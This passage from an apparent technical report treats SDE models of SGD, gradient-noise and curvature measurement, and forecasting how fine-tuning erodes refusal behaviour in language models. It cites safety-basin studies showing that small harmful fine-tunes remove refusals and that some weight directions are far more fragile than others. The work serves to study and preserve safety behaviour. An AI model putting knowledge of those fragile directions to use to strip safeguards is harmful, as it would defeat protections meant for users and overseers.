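With $\eta = 0.1$, $h = 10$ and $\Gamma = 150$, the coefficient of $V$ in the SDE is $-20 + 15 = -5$, so the predicted variance settles at $0.02d$. The bracket in the exact recursion is $0 + 1.5$, so the variance actually grows by at least half at every step. A weight that starts at the minimum has a variance of about $1.1d$ after 10 steps and more than ten million $d$ after 50. In general, the SDE predicts that the variance settles at a finite value whenever $\eta\Gamma < 2h$, but under SGD it does so only when $\eta\Gamma < h(2-\eta h)$. In this example $\eta\Gamma$ is 15, which is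 below the SDE's limit of 20 but above SGD's limit of 10.

A few repeated runs might not reveal the problem. Without the fresh noise $G_k$, the displacement in a typical run shrinks by about 35% per step, but the mean square displacement grows by 50% per step because a small number of runs that wander very far dominate the average. The problem therefore shows up as a spread across random seeds that is larger than forecast and comes mostly from one or two runs.

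Ignashin and colleagues repair the equation by adding the squared average gradient to the diffusion:

$$dw_t = -\nabla L(w_t)\,dt + \sqrt{\eta\bigl(D(w_t) + (\nabla L(w_t))^2\bigr)}\;dW_t,$$

where $D$ is the variance of the minibatch gradient. The mean square of an SGD step is $\eta^2$ times the sum of these two terms, and the standard equation keeps only $D$ in its diffusion. In the example, the coefficient of $V$ becomes $-20 + 10 + 15 = 5$, and the variance diverges as it should. When the variance is finite, the modified equation gives exactly the same long-run value as SGD.

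The second-order correction from the previous section doesn't help here, because it strengthens the pull towards the minimum and so lowers the predicted long-run variance, which is already too small. In the two-example problem, the prediction falls from 0.005 to 0.004975, further below the true value. The modified equation has its own drawback, since it adds noise wherever the average gradient is not zero. It would therefore predict a spread even for full-batch gradient descent, which has no randomness. This makes the modified equation better suited to weights that fluctuate around a minimum than to weights still travelling towards one.

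Ignashin and colleagues also tested the size of the mismatch on a language model with 6.6 million parameters. They started 50 SGD runs from the same checkpoint at each of three learning rates and measured the variance along the 20 sharpest directions, whose curvatures ranged from about 47 to 56. They fitted one noise constant at the lowest rate and used it at the other two. At $\eta = 0.001$ the standard SDE agreed with the discrete formula to within 3%. At $\eta = 0.010$ it underestimated the measured variance by about 23%, close to the 25% that $\eta h/2$ gives for a curvature of 50. The discrete formula had a median error below 10% at all three rates. The model was weak, with a validation loss of 6.63, but the experiment confirms that $\eta h$ predicts when the SDE's variance becomes inaccurate.

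### Moment equations for finite steps

*Stochastic learning flow* is a more thorough repair. In the paper of that name, Schmid and Murray (2026) derive equations for the mean and covariance of the weights across many repeated runs, without assuming that $\eta h$ is small. For one weight near a quadratic minimum, the variance follows

$$\frac{dV}{dt} + \frac{\eta}{2}\frac{d^2V}{dt^2} = (-2h + \eta h^2 + \eta\Gamma)\,V + \eta d.$$

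The right-hand side is the exact change in one step divided by $\eta$. The second derivative on the left accounts for this change happening over a finite time. The equation therefore gives the exact boundary between stable and unstable runs, although the growth rates near it are approximate. It also predicts no spread between runs of full-batch descent that start from the same weights.

For the example above, the growth factors below leave out the contribution of fresh gradient noise.

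| Description | Factor per step | Long-run variance |
|---|---|---|
| SDE with constant noise ($\Gamma$ ignored) | 0.14 | $0.005d$ |
| Standard SDE | 0.61 | $0.02d$ |
| Modified SDE | 1.65 | infinite |
| Stochastic learning flow | 1.51 | infinite |
| Exact SGD | 1.50 | infinite |

With many weights, the average run follows the slope of $L + \tfrac12\mathrm{Tr}(VH)$ rather than that of the training loss $L$ alone, where $V$ is now the covariance matrix of the weights. Noise therefore pushes the average towards regions of lower curvature. Schmid and Murray tested this on a small network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, using 256 runs of 200 steps from a shared starting point. Leaving out the covariance made the prediction of the average weights less accurate, increasingly so as the batch shrank. With low or moderate noise, the predicted total variance was within 10% of the measured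 value.

The method needs a covariance matrix with a row and a column for every weight, so it was tested only on networks with at most a few thousand weights. For a language model, a forecaster could solve the equations along a few chosen directions, but that would ignore any noise that spreads from one direction to another.

### The edge of stability

When $\eta h$ exceeds 2, the factor $1-\eta h$ is below $-1$, so each full-batch step overshoots the minimum and lands further from it than it began. On a quadratic loss the run would diverge, but neural network training usually doesn't. In full-batch training, the sharpness typically rises to about $2/\eta$ and then hovers there while the loss keeps falling. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) established this pattern and named it the edge of stability.

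In Schmid and Murray's equations, small oscillations along the sharpest direction grow once the sharpness passes $2/\eta$. As they grow, they push the average weights towards lower curvature, which reduces the sharpness, while ordinary training keeps raising it. The two effects balance at $2/\eta$. An SDE with constant noise has no such balance, because a weight returns to its minimum at any positive curvature. Higher-order corrections don't add one, because they form a series in powers of $\eta h$, which Schmid and Murray note converges only for $\eta h < 1$.

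Small batches and large learning rates keep the sharpness lower under minibatch SGD, so a value below $2/\eta$ does not prove that a run is safely away from the edge. Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, identified a different quantity that settles near $2/\eta$. They call it batch sharpness:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\bigl[g_B^\top H_B\, g_B\bigr]}{\mathbb{E}\,|g_B|^2}.$$

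Here $g_B$ and $H_B$ are the gradient and Hessian of the loss on one minibatch $B$. The ratio measures the curvature of the minibatch's loss along the step that the minibatch produces. In image classifiers trained on two datasets, the ratio rose to about $2/\eta$ and stayed near that value for a range of batch sizes, while the ordinary sharpness settled lower. At a learning rate of 1/200, for example, $2/\eta$ is 400, and the sharpness levelled off further below 400 when the batch was smaller.

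Oscillation alone does not show that a run has reached this edge, because minibatch noise makes the weights jitter even in a nearly flat region. Andreyev and Beneventano separate the two cases by raising the learning rate or reducing the batch size partway through a run. If noise is the only cause, the fluctuations grow and quickly settle at a new size. If curvature is limiting the run, the weights leave their current valley and the loss surges. A forecaster can try this test on a copy of the run, and a surge means that the SDE omits something important about the dynamics.

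Variation in curvature explains part of the lower sharpness. Suppose that the curvature along the sharpest direction varies between training examples with variance $q h^2$. Apart from a small correction, Schmid and Murray find that the variance of the weights diverges once the curvature exceeds

$$\frac{2}{\eta\,(1 + q/S)}.$$

In the one-weight example, $q/S = 1.5$, so the threshold is 8, which is below both $2/\eta = 20$ and the actual curvature of 10. If the batch size was 16, quadrupling it to 64 would raise the threshold to 14.5 and make the variance finite.

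Researchers only partly agree on the explanation. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) attributes the gap to gradient noise and keeps the threshold itself at $2/\eta$. Schmid and Murray object that this is incomplete if it covers only the sharpest direction, because noise also adds variance in other directions. They add that typical runs can stay bounded with sharpness somewhat above $2/\eta$, even after the variance across runs has diverged. Where real runs settle between these limits is an open question.

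Momentum and Adam change the threshold. For a quadratic loss and full batches, Adam with its rescaling held fixed is stable up to a curvature of

$$\frac{2(1+\beta_1)}{\eta\,(1-\beta_1)},$$

which is $38/\eta$ for $\beta_1 = 0.9$. This refers to the curvature after Adam's rescaling, not to the ordinary sharpness. Full-batch Adam also trains in an oscillating regime near a characteristic value, according to earlier work that Andreyev and Beneventano review. Their own measure covers minibatch SGD, and Schmid and Murray leave momentum and adaptive methods to future work. A forecaster using minibatch Adam therefore has less to go on and should rely more on direct simulation.

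Fine-tuning may begin well below the edge of stability. If earlier SGD training left the sharpness near 2 divided by its learning rate, and fine-tuning uses a tenth of that rate, then $\eta h$ starts at about 0.2, provided the new data don't change the curvature much. The SDE would then understate the variance by about 10%. The sharpness can rise during the run, so one measurement at the start is not enough.

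### The shape of the noise

The SDE uses Brownian motion, which makes very large sudden movements extremely unlikely. In 2019 Simsekli, Sagun and Gurbuzbalaban argued that gradient noise in deep networks is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are far more common than under a Gaussian distribution. They replaced Brownian motion with a process that makes occasional large jumps. If they are right, one jump could carry a run out of a basin where the Brownian model predicts it would stay for a very long time.

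The tail index measures how common extreme values are. It is the largest power $a$ for which the average of $|x|^a$ is finite. A Gaussian has an infinite index, and a distribution with an index below 2 has infinite variance. The 2019 model used $\alpha$-stable distributions, whose index is always below 2 unless they are Gaussian.

Li, Malladi and Arora (2021) disputed the measurements in *On the Validity of Modeling SGD with Stochastic Differential Equations (SDEs)*, proving that the method used to detect heavy tails could classify Gaussian noise as non-Gaussian. They also trained image classifiers with either minibatch noise or Gaussian noise of the same covariance, and both reached about 89% test accuracy. This is good evidence that the shape of the noise matters little for accuracy, but weaker evidence about rare escapes, which hardly affect average accuracy.

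Another reply is that the weights are heavy-tailed, but that Gaussian noise can produce this without jumps. If the noise gets stronger as the weights move away from the minimum, it can push them further out, an effect that an SDE with constant noise cannot reproduce. Li, Tai and E had already given a model in 2018 in which this feedback makes the variance diverge, even though the drift always points back towards the minimum.

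*Emergence of heavy tails in homogenized stochastic gradient descent* (Jiao and Keller-Ressel, 2024) models SGD on linear regression with an SDE driven by Brownian motion, in which the noise grows with the loss. With negligible regularisation, the tail index of the weights is at most $1 + 2S/(\eta h)$, where $S$ is the batch size, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $h$ is the sharpness. With a batch size of 1 and $\eta h = 1$, the index can't exceed 3. With a batch size of 16, a learning rate of 0.001 and a sharpness of 100, the upper bound is 321. The lower bound is smaller than the upper bound by the sum of the other curvatures divided by the sharpness, so heavy tails in the second example would require hundreds of other directions about as sharp as the sharpest.

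The theory was compared with 1,000 SGD runs per setting, on regression problems and a small three-layer network. A Student's $t$ distribution, which can have heavy tails and still have finite variance, fitted the final weights well. Statistical tests rejected the $\alpha$-stable distribution in every setting. So heavy-tailed weights alone are not enough to conclude that the noise in each step is heavy-tailed, or that a forecaster must stop using Brownian motion to model it.

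The finite step size still matters. In the one-weight example, every random quantity is Gaussian, yet the weight's distribution has a tail index of 2.33 under the standard SDE and about 1.08 under exact SGD. Far from the minimum, a displacement ten times as large is about 200 times rarer under the SDE, but only 12 times rarer under exact SGD. A forecaster who used the right kind of noise but ignored the step size would greatly underestimate the chance of a large movement.

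The language-model test by Ignashin and colleagues gives some support for finite variance, since the spread along the sharpest directions levelled off near the predicted value. But 50 runs at each learning rate are too few to measure the tail of the distribution, and an event with a probability of one in a thousand would probably not have appeared.

A forecaster can check a particular run by repeating it from one checkpoint with different random seeds and seeing whether the estimated variance settles as repeats are added. If individual new runs keep changing the estimate, the variance may be infinite, and the forecaster should report the fraction of runs that pass a threshold, counted directly from many repeats, instead of a mean and standard deviation. Schmid and Murray calculated the Hill index, an estimate of the tail index from the largest observations, for the losses of their repeated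 runs. The error in their predicted variance grew as this index fell.

### The time horizon

An SDE that passes all these checks over 1,000 steps may still fail over a million, because the usual theorems cover only a fixed span of model time. *On uniform-in-time diffusion approximation for stochastic gradient descent* (Li and Wang, 2022) gives conditions under which the approximation holds for all time.

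With the second-order correction, each step of SGD introduces an error of order $\eta^3$ into the prediction. If the average loss is strongly convex, each error shrinks by a factor of about $e^{-\beta t}$ over a time $t$, for some positive $\beta$. The errors from all past steps then add up to order $\eta^2$, however long the run lasts. Li and Wang also assume that the learning rate is sufficiently small and that each minibatch loss pulls the weights back from far away, but they don't assume that each minibatch loss is convex.

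The average loss only has to be strongly convex in the region that SGD visits, so the result can cover fluctuations around one minimum. It can't cover a path over a barrier, where the loss curves downwards, or drift along exactly flat directions. Forecasts of that drift have to rely on the theorems for a fixed time.

Without convexity, old errors can grow like $e^{\alpha t}$ instead of shrinking. Li and Wang's argument then covers only model times up to a constant multiple of $\ln(1/\eta)$. This logarithm is 6.9 for $\eta = 0.001$ and only 13.8 for $\eta = 0.000001$. At a fixed batch size, halving the learning rate adds only 0.69 to the logarithm but roughly squares the exponential factor in the escape time. As the learning rate falls, the escape time therefore soon exceeds the time the theorem covers. Li and Wang point out that an earlier analysis of SGD near local minima had taken the uniform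 approximation for granted.

Ankirchner and Perko (2024) classify both gradient flow and the SDE as first-order approximations of SGD over any fixed time. Gradient flow never crosses a barrier, so a theorem that gives both the same order of accuracy cannot show that the SDE's escape time is right.

A small error in the predicted variance can cause a large error in the predicted escape time. Suppose a run in a parabolic basin escapes once the weight reaches a certain distance from the minimum, with a mean time proportional to $e^{20}$. An SDE that underestimates the variance by 23%, as in the language-model test at the highest learning rate, would replace the 20 with about 26, making the predicted time about 400 times too long. A short run would not expose this error, because the weight would stay in the basin under either calculation.

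### Testing the approximation directly

Until 2021 there was no practical way to compare SGD with its SDE on a full-sized network, because a standard numerical solution needs the full gradient and the noise covariance at many small time steps. Li, Malladi and Arora then introduced stochastic variance amplified gradient (SVAG), which needs less computation. It replaces each SGD step with $\ell$ smaller ones and increases the gradient noise to compensate.

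Each small step uses the learning rate $\eta/\ell$ and combines the gradients $g_1$ and $g_2$ of two independent minibatches:

$$\frac{1+\sqrt{2\ell-1}}{2}\,g_1 + \frac{1-\sqrt{2\ell-1}}{2}\,g_2.$$

The two coefficients sum to 1, so the average gradient stays the same. Their squares sum to $\ell$, so the covariance is $\ell$ times as large, and the noise per unit of model time does not change. At $\ell = 1$ the second coefficient is zero and the method is ordinary SGD. As $\ell$ grows, the method approaches the SDE for the original learning rate, with an error proportional to $1/\ell$. The SDE therefore describes the run well, for whatever the forecaster is measuring, if the results hardly change as $\ell$ increases, but not if they settle on values different from those of ordinary SGD.

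On common image classifiers, Li, Malladi and Arora found that small values of $\ell$ were enough for SVAG to converge, and that its accuracy curves closely followed SGD's in many standard settings. The approximation failed for larger batches under the linear scaling rule. In one network trained on CIFAR-10 with a batch size of 1,024, SVAG converged to a different curve from SGD's.

They also derived a warning sign for networks with normalisation layers, whose output does not change when all the relevant weights are multiplied by the same positive number. If the total variance of the minibatch gradient is smaller than the squared length of the full gradient once training with weight decay has reached a steady state, the SDE and SGD must differ by a factor of more than $\sqrt2$ in at least one of the squared weight norm, the squared gradient and the noise variance. Larger batches make this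 failure more likely because they reduce the noise. Ignashin and colleagues later added the squared gradient to the diffusion.

This test is needed even when the linear scaling rule works. Li, Malladi and Arora constructed a case in which the rule works at every learning rate and batch size, although SGD never behaves like its SDE. Matching results at two batch sizes therefore show that the rule works for that run, but not that the SDE describes it.

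Malladi and colleagues extended SVAG to RMSprop and Adam in 2022. The adaptive version also changes the averaging settings and $\epsilon$, so that the optimiser averages over the same span of model time as the steps become smaller. *Adaptive Methods Are Preferable in High Privacy Settings* (2026) lists further studies in which SDEs closely tracked their optimisers on several types of network, including convolutional networks and vision transformers. It notes that SDEs can break down at large learning rates, but suggests that once an equation captures the effects of curvature, more accuracy would add little. That is reasonable for the loss of a stable run, but a poor guide near the edge of stability, where a missing term can turn an infinite variance into a finite one.

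Li, Malladi and Arora compared accuracy curves, which do not show whether a fine-tuned behaviour also follows the SDE. A forecaster can check this by measuring the behaviour loss. For a run of 1,000 steps, $\ell = 4$ takes 4,000 steps and 8,000 minibatch gradients, eight times as many gradients as the original run. Repeating both the original and the $\ell = 4$ run with several seeds would show whether the average behaviour loss and its spread agree over the period covered by the original 1,000 steps.

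## Measuring the gradient noise and the sensitivity of the behaviour

To use an SDE that passes these checks, the forecaster still needs the covariance $C$ of the gradient noise, the Hessian $H$ of the training loss and the Fisher matrix $F$ of the behaviour. For a language model, these matrices are far too large to compute in full. Even for one LoRA adapter with 131,072 trained weights, $H$ has 17 billion entries. The forecaster therefore has to use a summary of each matrix or its values along a few chosen directions.

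### Gradient noise from two batch sizes

The average squared length of a minibatch gradient $g_S$ is the squared length of the full gradient plus a contribution from noise:

$$\mathbb{E}\,|g_S|^2 = |\nabla L|^2 + \frac{\mathrm{tr}(C)}{S}.$$

The trace $\mathrm{tr}(C)$ is the variance of the gradient across examples, added up over all the weights. Measurements at a small batch size $s$ and a large one $S$ give two equations with two unknowns, whose solution is

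$$\mathrm{tr}(C) = \frac{|g_s|^2-|g_S|^2}{1/s-1/S}, \qquad |\nabla L|^2 = \frac{S|g_S|^2-s|g_s|^2}{S-s}.$$

Suppose four processors each compute a gradient on 4 examples, and training uses the average over all 16. If the squared length averages 2.6 for the separate gradients and 0.725 for the combined gradient, then $\mathrm{tr}(C) = 1.875/0.1875 = 10$ and $|\nabla L|^2 = 1.2/12 = 0.1$. *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (McCandlish, Kaplan and colleagues, 2018) introduced this method, which needs almost no extra computation when training is already split across processors. In the earlier SGD run of 1,000 steps, with a noise scale of $6.25\times10^{-5}$ and a model time of 1, noise with a trace of 10 would move the weights a root-mean-square distance of 0.025 if the loss were flat in every direction.

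The gradient noise is easier to measure than the gradient itself. If the large-batch value were 5% too high, the estimate of $\mathrm{tr}(C)$ would fall by 2%, but the estimate of $|\nabla L|^2$ would rise by 48%. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) used batch sizes of 1 and 64 and averaged over 4,096 batches, and some of their individual estimates of $|\nabla L|^2$ were negative. To estimate the ratio of the two quantities, it is better to average each one separately before dividing, because an average of ratios is biased. *Normalization Layer Per-Example Gradients are Sufficient to Predict Gradient Noise Scale* (2024) describes an alternative that uses the gradients of individual examples, so its precision doesn't depend on how many processors share the work.

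The trace does not show in which directions the noise is largest. To measure the noise along a unit vector $v$, the forecaster can compute the variance of the minibatch gradients' components along $v$ and multiply it by $S$. With 200 minibatches, the standard error is about 10% if the components are roughly Gaussian. *Robust Langevin Sampling under State-Dependent Heavy-Tailed Noise with Applications to LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) checks that assumption, and whether the noise changes during the run, by subtracting the gradient over the whole training set from gradients on minibatches of 4, with the LoRA weights held fixed at a checkpoint. Computing the full gradient takes one pass through the data, which is practical for most fine-tuning sets.

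### The critical batch size

Researchers call the ratio $\mathrm{tr}(C)/|\nabla L|^2$ the gradient noise scale, but "noise-to-signal ratio" is a safer name because the SDE has a different noise scale, $\eta/S$. In the example the ratio is 100, so the noise variance equals the squared gradient at a batch size of 100 and is 6.25 times as large at a batch size of 16. The Adam equation of Malladi and colleagues requires noise to dominate, which a forecaster can check with this ratio.

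McCandlish and colleagues proposed the ratio as an estimate of the critical batch size, beyond which larger batches bring diminishing returns. On a quadratic loss, one SGD step changes the expected loss by

$$-\eta|\nabla L|^2 + \tfrac12\eta^2\Bigl(\nabla L^\top H\,\nabla L + \frac{\mathrm{tr}(HC)}{S}\Bigr).$$

The two terms in the bracket are equal when $S = \mathrm{tr}(HC)/(\nabla L^\top H\,\nabla L)$. If the curvature is the same in every direction, $H$ cancels and leaves the noise-to-signal ratio. The estimate therefore assumes plain SGD and equal curvature, and language-model training usually satisfies neither assumption.

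Merrill and colleagues measured the critical batch size directly by training copies of two language models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, from several checkpoints. They trained the copies at different batch sizes for 2 billion tokens and looked for the largest batch that did not raise the loss by more than 0.01. This batch size grew quickly from near zero and levelled off at around 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens each. The noise-to-signal ratio underestimated it by several orders of magnitude. *OpenGNS* (Aach, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller discrepancy across 433 runs with models of up to 1 billion parameters. The ratio was too low for language and image-generation models and too high for image classifiers. *OpenGNS* uses a stricter definition of the critical batch size, which allows at most 20% extra computation, and suggests that Merrill and colleagues measured something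 closer to the largest batch that training can tolerate. Under either definition, a poor prediction of the critical batch size doesn't mean that the estimate of $\mathrm{tr}(C)$ is wrong.

The ratio also depends on the settings of the run. McCandlish and colleagues cut $\eta/S$ by a factor of 16 partway through training, and the ratio rose by a factor of 16 until they restored the original $\eta/S$. This is expected for a quadratic loss, because weaker noise leaves the weights closer to the minimum, where the average gradient is smaller. A forecaster should therefore measure the ratio at the run's own learning rate and batch size.

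Two recent studies cover training after pre-training. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, trained a 30-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. Between 64 and 1,024 prompts per batch, the length of the gradient fell as the batch size to the power $-0.468$, close to the $-0.5$ expected when noise dominates. Doubling the batch from 2,048 to 4,096 prompts reduced the length only to 82% of its previous value, compared with the 71% expected when noise dominates. Applying the two-batch formula to that last pair gives a noise-to-signal ratio of about 3,700 prompts, a rough estimate because the values are medians from separate runs. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Beware of the Batch Size*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model with LoRA and found that batch size alone could change accuracy by more than 10%, even when the learning rate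 was tuned for each batch size. The best batch size depended on the size of the dataset and hardly at all on the adapter's rank or the size of the model. A smaller model could therefore provide a first estimate of the noise, provided it trains on the full dataset.

### Curvature along chosen directions

The Hessian is too large to store, but its product with a vector is cheap. Two gradients give

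$$Hv \approx \frac{\nabla L(w+\epsilon v) - \nabla L(w-\epsilon v)}{2\epsilon}$$

for a small $\epsilon$, and automatic differentiation gives the exact product at a similar cost. The number $v^\top Hv$ is the curvature along $v$. Multiplying a random vector by $H$ again and again, and rescaling it each time, turns it towards the direction of largest curvature, so a few dozen products usually give the sharpness.

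Flat directions are much harder to measure. If estimates of the curvature from single minibatches have a standard deviation of 1, it takes 10,000 of them to reach a standard error of 0.01. The difference between a curvature of 0.01 and zero hardly matters over a model time of 1, because at least 99% of a displacement remains in either case. Over a time of 100, only 37% remains at a curvature of 0.01, while all of it remains at zero curvature.

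Approximations built for optimisation can leave out these directions. In *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2026) approximate the inverse Hessian of a LoRA adapter from about ten pairs, each consisting of a small step and the change in gradient it causes. They discard pairs with almost no curvature to keep the calculation stable. That suits their aim of repairing a model's refusals, but forecasting drift depends most on the discarded directions.

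To measure the sensitivity of the behaviour, the forecaster can project the Fisher matrix onto $k$ chosen directions. The forecaster samples a response $y$ from the model, computes the gradient of $\log p(y)$, and takes its components along the $k$ directions. Averaging the pairwise products of these components over many prompts and responses gives a $k\times k$ matrix. This requires one gradient per response.

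The responses must come from the model itself. In the earlier example of one weight and a 95% refusal rate, the gradient of the log-probability is 0.05 for a refusal and $-0.95$ for a compliant answer. The correct Fisher value is the average squared gradient, $0.95\times0.05^2 + 0.05\times0.95^2 = 0.0475$. A dataset containing only refusals would give 0.0025, one-nineteenth of that. Nearly all of the correct value comes from the rare compliant answers, so measuring a very reliable behaviour takes many samples. If the model refuses 99.9% of the time, 1,000 responses have a 37% chance of including no compliant answer.

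| Measurement | Approximate cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Hessian-vector product | two gradients per direction | all other directions |
| Sharpness by repeated products | a few dozen products | flat directions |
| Projected Fisher matrix | one gradient per sampled response | rare responses, large displacements |
| Random weight perturbation | one behaviour test per perturbed model | a few sensitive directions among billions |

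### Safety basins

The last method in the table changes the weights at random and measures the behaviour directly, so it can detect an abrupt loss that a quadratic formula would not predict. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, applied it to four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (LLaMA2, LLaMA3, Mistral and Vicuna). They drew a random direction, scaled it to the size of the weights in each layer, and moved the weights along it by up to half that size either way. At each of 20 steps, they counted how many of 80 harmful requests the model failed to refuse.

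All four models kept refusing within a region around the original weights and stopped abruptly outside it. Peng and colleagues named this region the safety basin. General ability instead peaked at the original weights and declined gradually. Each step was about 5% of the weights' size, so the apparently abrupt edge could be a gradual decline over roughly that distance. The models' responses were also deterministic, so a forecaster who measured the probability of refusal instead would see the decline earlier.

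Their score, VISAGE, averages the safety margin over the perturbed models, excluding those that fail on every request. It therefore measures the depth of the basin more than its width. A model that refused every request up to a sharp edge would score 100 however far away the edge was. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) treats the score as a measure of volume and uses 100 random directions, whereas Peng and colleagues used three.

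These experiments help in judging the effect of diffusion. If a typical weight has size 0.02, the earlier Adam run of 1,000 steps at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ moves it by about 0.0003 through noise alone, or 1.6% of its size. At the same learning rate, noise would take 40,000 steps to move it by 10%. Noise spread evenly over the weights is therefore unlikely to carry a short run out of a basin that extends that far. Systematic movement can still change behaviour greatly with little data. When Peng and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA2 on 100 harmful examples, the share of 520 harmful requests that it failed to refuse rose from 0.2% to 95.4%.

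Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *AsFT* that the basin is much narrower in some directions than in others. They compared the direction from a base model to its safety-trained version with the direction in which fine-tuning on harmful data moves the weights. Llama-2-7B tolerated a relative perturbation of 0.129 along the first but only 0.0099 along the second, a 13-fold difference. The tolerances were 0.659 and 0.0149 for Qwen-2-7B, and 0.307 and 0.0046 for Gemma-2-9B. Yang and colleagues also stress that the harmful direction is nearly at right angles to the safety-training direction, but this is weak evidence of special structure because almost any two unrelated directions in so large a space are nearly at right angles.

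A basin can also keep its shape while the behaviour changes. Bach and colleagues compared three models' losses on 330 harmful instructions before and after fine-tuning on ordinary instructions. The losses before and after had a correlation between 0.85 and 0.995 across the harmful instructions, but never above 0.55 on the fine-tuning task. For Llama-3-8B, they also mapped the loss along two gradient-derived directions, with coefficients up to 0.01. The curvature pattern changed by 1.46% on harmful content and 20.37% on general instructions.

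Yet LoRA fine-tuning raised the rate of harmful responses from 1.4% to 25.5% for Llama-3.1-8B, and from zero to more than 20% for the other two models. A correlation can't detect this kind of change, because it stays at 1 when the loss on every harmful example falls by the same amount. Small weight changes restored most refusals, which supports Bach and colleagues' conclusion that fine-tuning displaces safety behaviour without erasing it. But a preserved landscape is not evidence that the behaviour will last.

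### Why random directions can mislead

If a behaviour depends on 10 directions in a model with 7 billion weights, a random perturbation puts on average $10/(7\times10^9)$ of its squared length into those directions. Its component along them is therefore about 0.00004 of its total length, so an update aimed at those directions could do the same damage with about 1/26,000 of the length.

Testing more random directions barely helps, because the chance that any one of them has a cosine above 0.01 with a given direction is around $e^{-350{,}000}$. In so many dimensions, nearly all random directions give the same result, which also explains why Peng and colleagues got a stable average from only three. Tests that add Gaussian noise to compare models trained for longer have the same limitation.

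Training updates follow gradients, so they are not random in this sense. Peng and colleagues note that a training path occupies very few dimensions and that a random direction is almost perpendicular to it, so they plotted their fine-tuning runs along the line from the first weights to the last. Before training, a forecaster can similarly perturb the model along the average gradient of the new data, or along the displacement from a short pilot run. Testing the leading directions of the projected Fisher matrix is also useful, since these show where the behaviour is fragile even if the pilot run did not move that way. The main question in downstream fine-tuning is how much these fragile directions overlap with the directions in which training moves the model.

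### Rescaling the weights

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues objected in 2017 that sharpness can change when the network's function does not. For example, a network that multiplies its input by two weights, $a$ and $b$, with loss $\tfrac12(ab-1)^2$, computes the same function with zero loss at $(1, 1)$ and $(10, 0.1)$. The sharpness at such a minimum is $a^2+b^2$, which is 2 for the first pair and about 100 for the second. A perturbation of fixed size could therefore make one model look robust and another that computes the same function look fragile.

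One response is to measure each perturbation relative to the weight it changes, as in the adaptive sharpness measure that Kwon and colleagues proposed in 2021. In the example, this amounts to multiplying the rows and columns of the Hessian by $a$ and $b$, which gives a largest eigenvalue of $2(ab)^2 = 2$ for both pairs. Peng and colleagues scale by layer, which removes the effect of rescaling whole layers but not of rescaling single neurons within them.

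The scale-invariant measure is better for comparing basins between models, but it should not replace the ordinary Hessian in the SDE, because SGD is sensitive to the rescaling. At a learning rate of 0.1, $\eta h$ is 0.2 for the first pair, which is stable, and about 10 for the second, which is unstable. The two copies respond identically to every prompt but would behave very differently under further training. The same is true of rescaling the two factors of a LoRA adapter.

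### How many repeated runs

A change in behaviour after one run could come from drift or from the random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training. When the run is repeated from the same checkpoint with different seeds, the mean change estimates the systematic part and the spread estimates the random part. For LoRA, the forecaster should also give the adapter the same random starting values in every run, or the spread will include their effect as well as that of gradient noise.

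Fine-tuning studies often use three seeds, as Lee and Lee did for their main results. *FIM-LoRA* (2026), which chooses each adapter's rank from estimates of gradient variance, shows that three seeds can be too few to detect small differences. Using 32 batches instead of 8 for those estimates changed accuracy by between $-0.90$ and $+0.70$ percentage points, all within seed-to-seed noise. The seed variance of refusal may differ from that of accuracy, so a forecaster has to estimate it from a pilot.

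A standard power calculation then gives the number of runs needed. The table assumes roughly Gaussian variation between seeds, a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real change.

| True change in the mean | Runs, compared with a known starting value | Runs in each group, comparing two settings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seed standard deviations | 5 | 6 |
| 1 seed standard deviation | 10 | 17 |
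| 0.5 seed standard deviations | 34 | 64 |

If refusal starts at 95% and varies by 2 percentage points between seeds, 10 runs should be enough to detect an average fall of 2 points. The test set also adds noise, even if the weights never change. With one sampled response per prompt, the standard error of a 95% refusal rate can be as large as 2.4 points for 80 prompts, but is at most 1 point for 520.

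Estimating the spread takes more runs than many experiments use. After three runs, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation extends from about half the measured value to more than six times it. After 20 runs, it extends from 0.76 to 1.46 times the measured value. Estimating the probability of a rare failure takes even more runs. If none of 30 runs loses the behaviour, the chance of losing it could still be as high as 9.5% at 95% confidence, and ruling out a 1% chance takes 299 runs without a failure.

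Saving checkpoints during each run gives another way to tell drift from noise. If the average gradient and the noise are constant, the mean displacement grows in proportion to time, while the spread grows with its square root. Doubling the length of the runs therefore roughly halves the number of runs needed to detect the drift, as long as the behaviour changes in proportion to the displacement.

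## Forecasting gradual drift when training continues on the same objective

Continued training on the same objective is the easiest case to forecast because the stochastic differential equation does not change. If the training data include examples of the behaviour, weakening it raises the training loss, and the drift term pulls the weights back. A behaviour that does not affect the current training loss is at greater risk, because noise can move the weights and nothing pulls them back. Examples include a behaviour left over from an earlier stage of training and the refusal of a kind of request that is missing from the current data.

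### One direction, solved exactly

Near a minimum, the SDE along one eigenvector of the Hessian is an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process:

$$dw_t = -h\,w_t\,dt + \sqrt{\eta c/S}\;dW_t.$$

Here $h$ is the curvature and $c$ is the variance of the gradient across training examples, both along that direction. Multiplying by $e^{ht}$ and integrating gives

$$w_t = w_0\,e^{-ht} + \sqrt{\eta c/S}\int_0^t e^{-h(t-u)}\,dW_u.$$

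The first term is the starting displacement, which decays. The second adds up all the noise so far, with older noise counting for less. Since $t = \eta k$ after $k$ steps, the variance is

$$V_k = \frac{\eta c}{2hS}\left(1 - e^{-2h\eta k}\right).$$

The variance reaches 86% of its final value, $\eta c/(2hS)$, after $1/(\eta h)$ steps. With no curvature, the effect of past noise never fades, so the variance grows without limit, as $V_k = \eta^2 c k/S$. A nearly flat direction behaves like a flat one until the run approaches $1/(\eta h)$ steps.

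### From weights to behaviour

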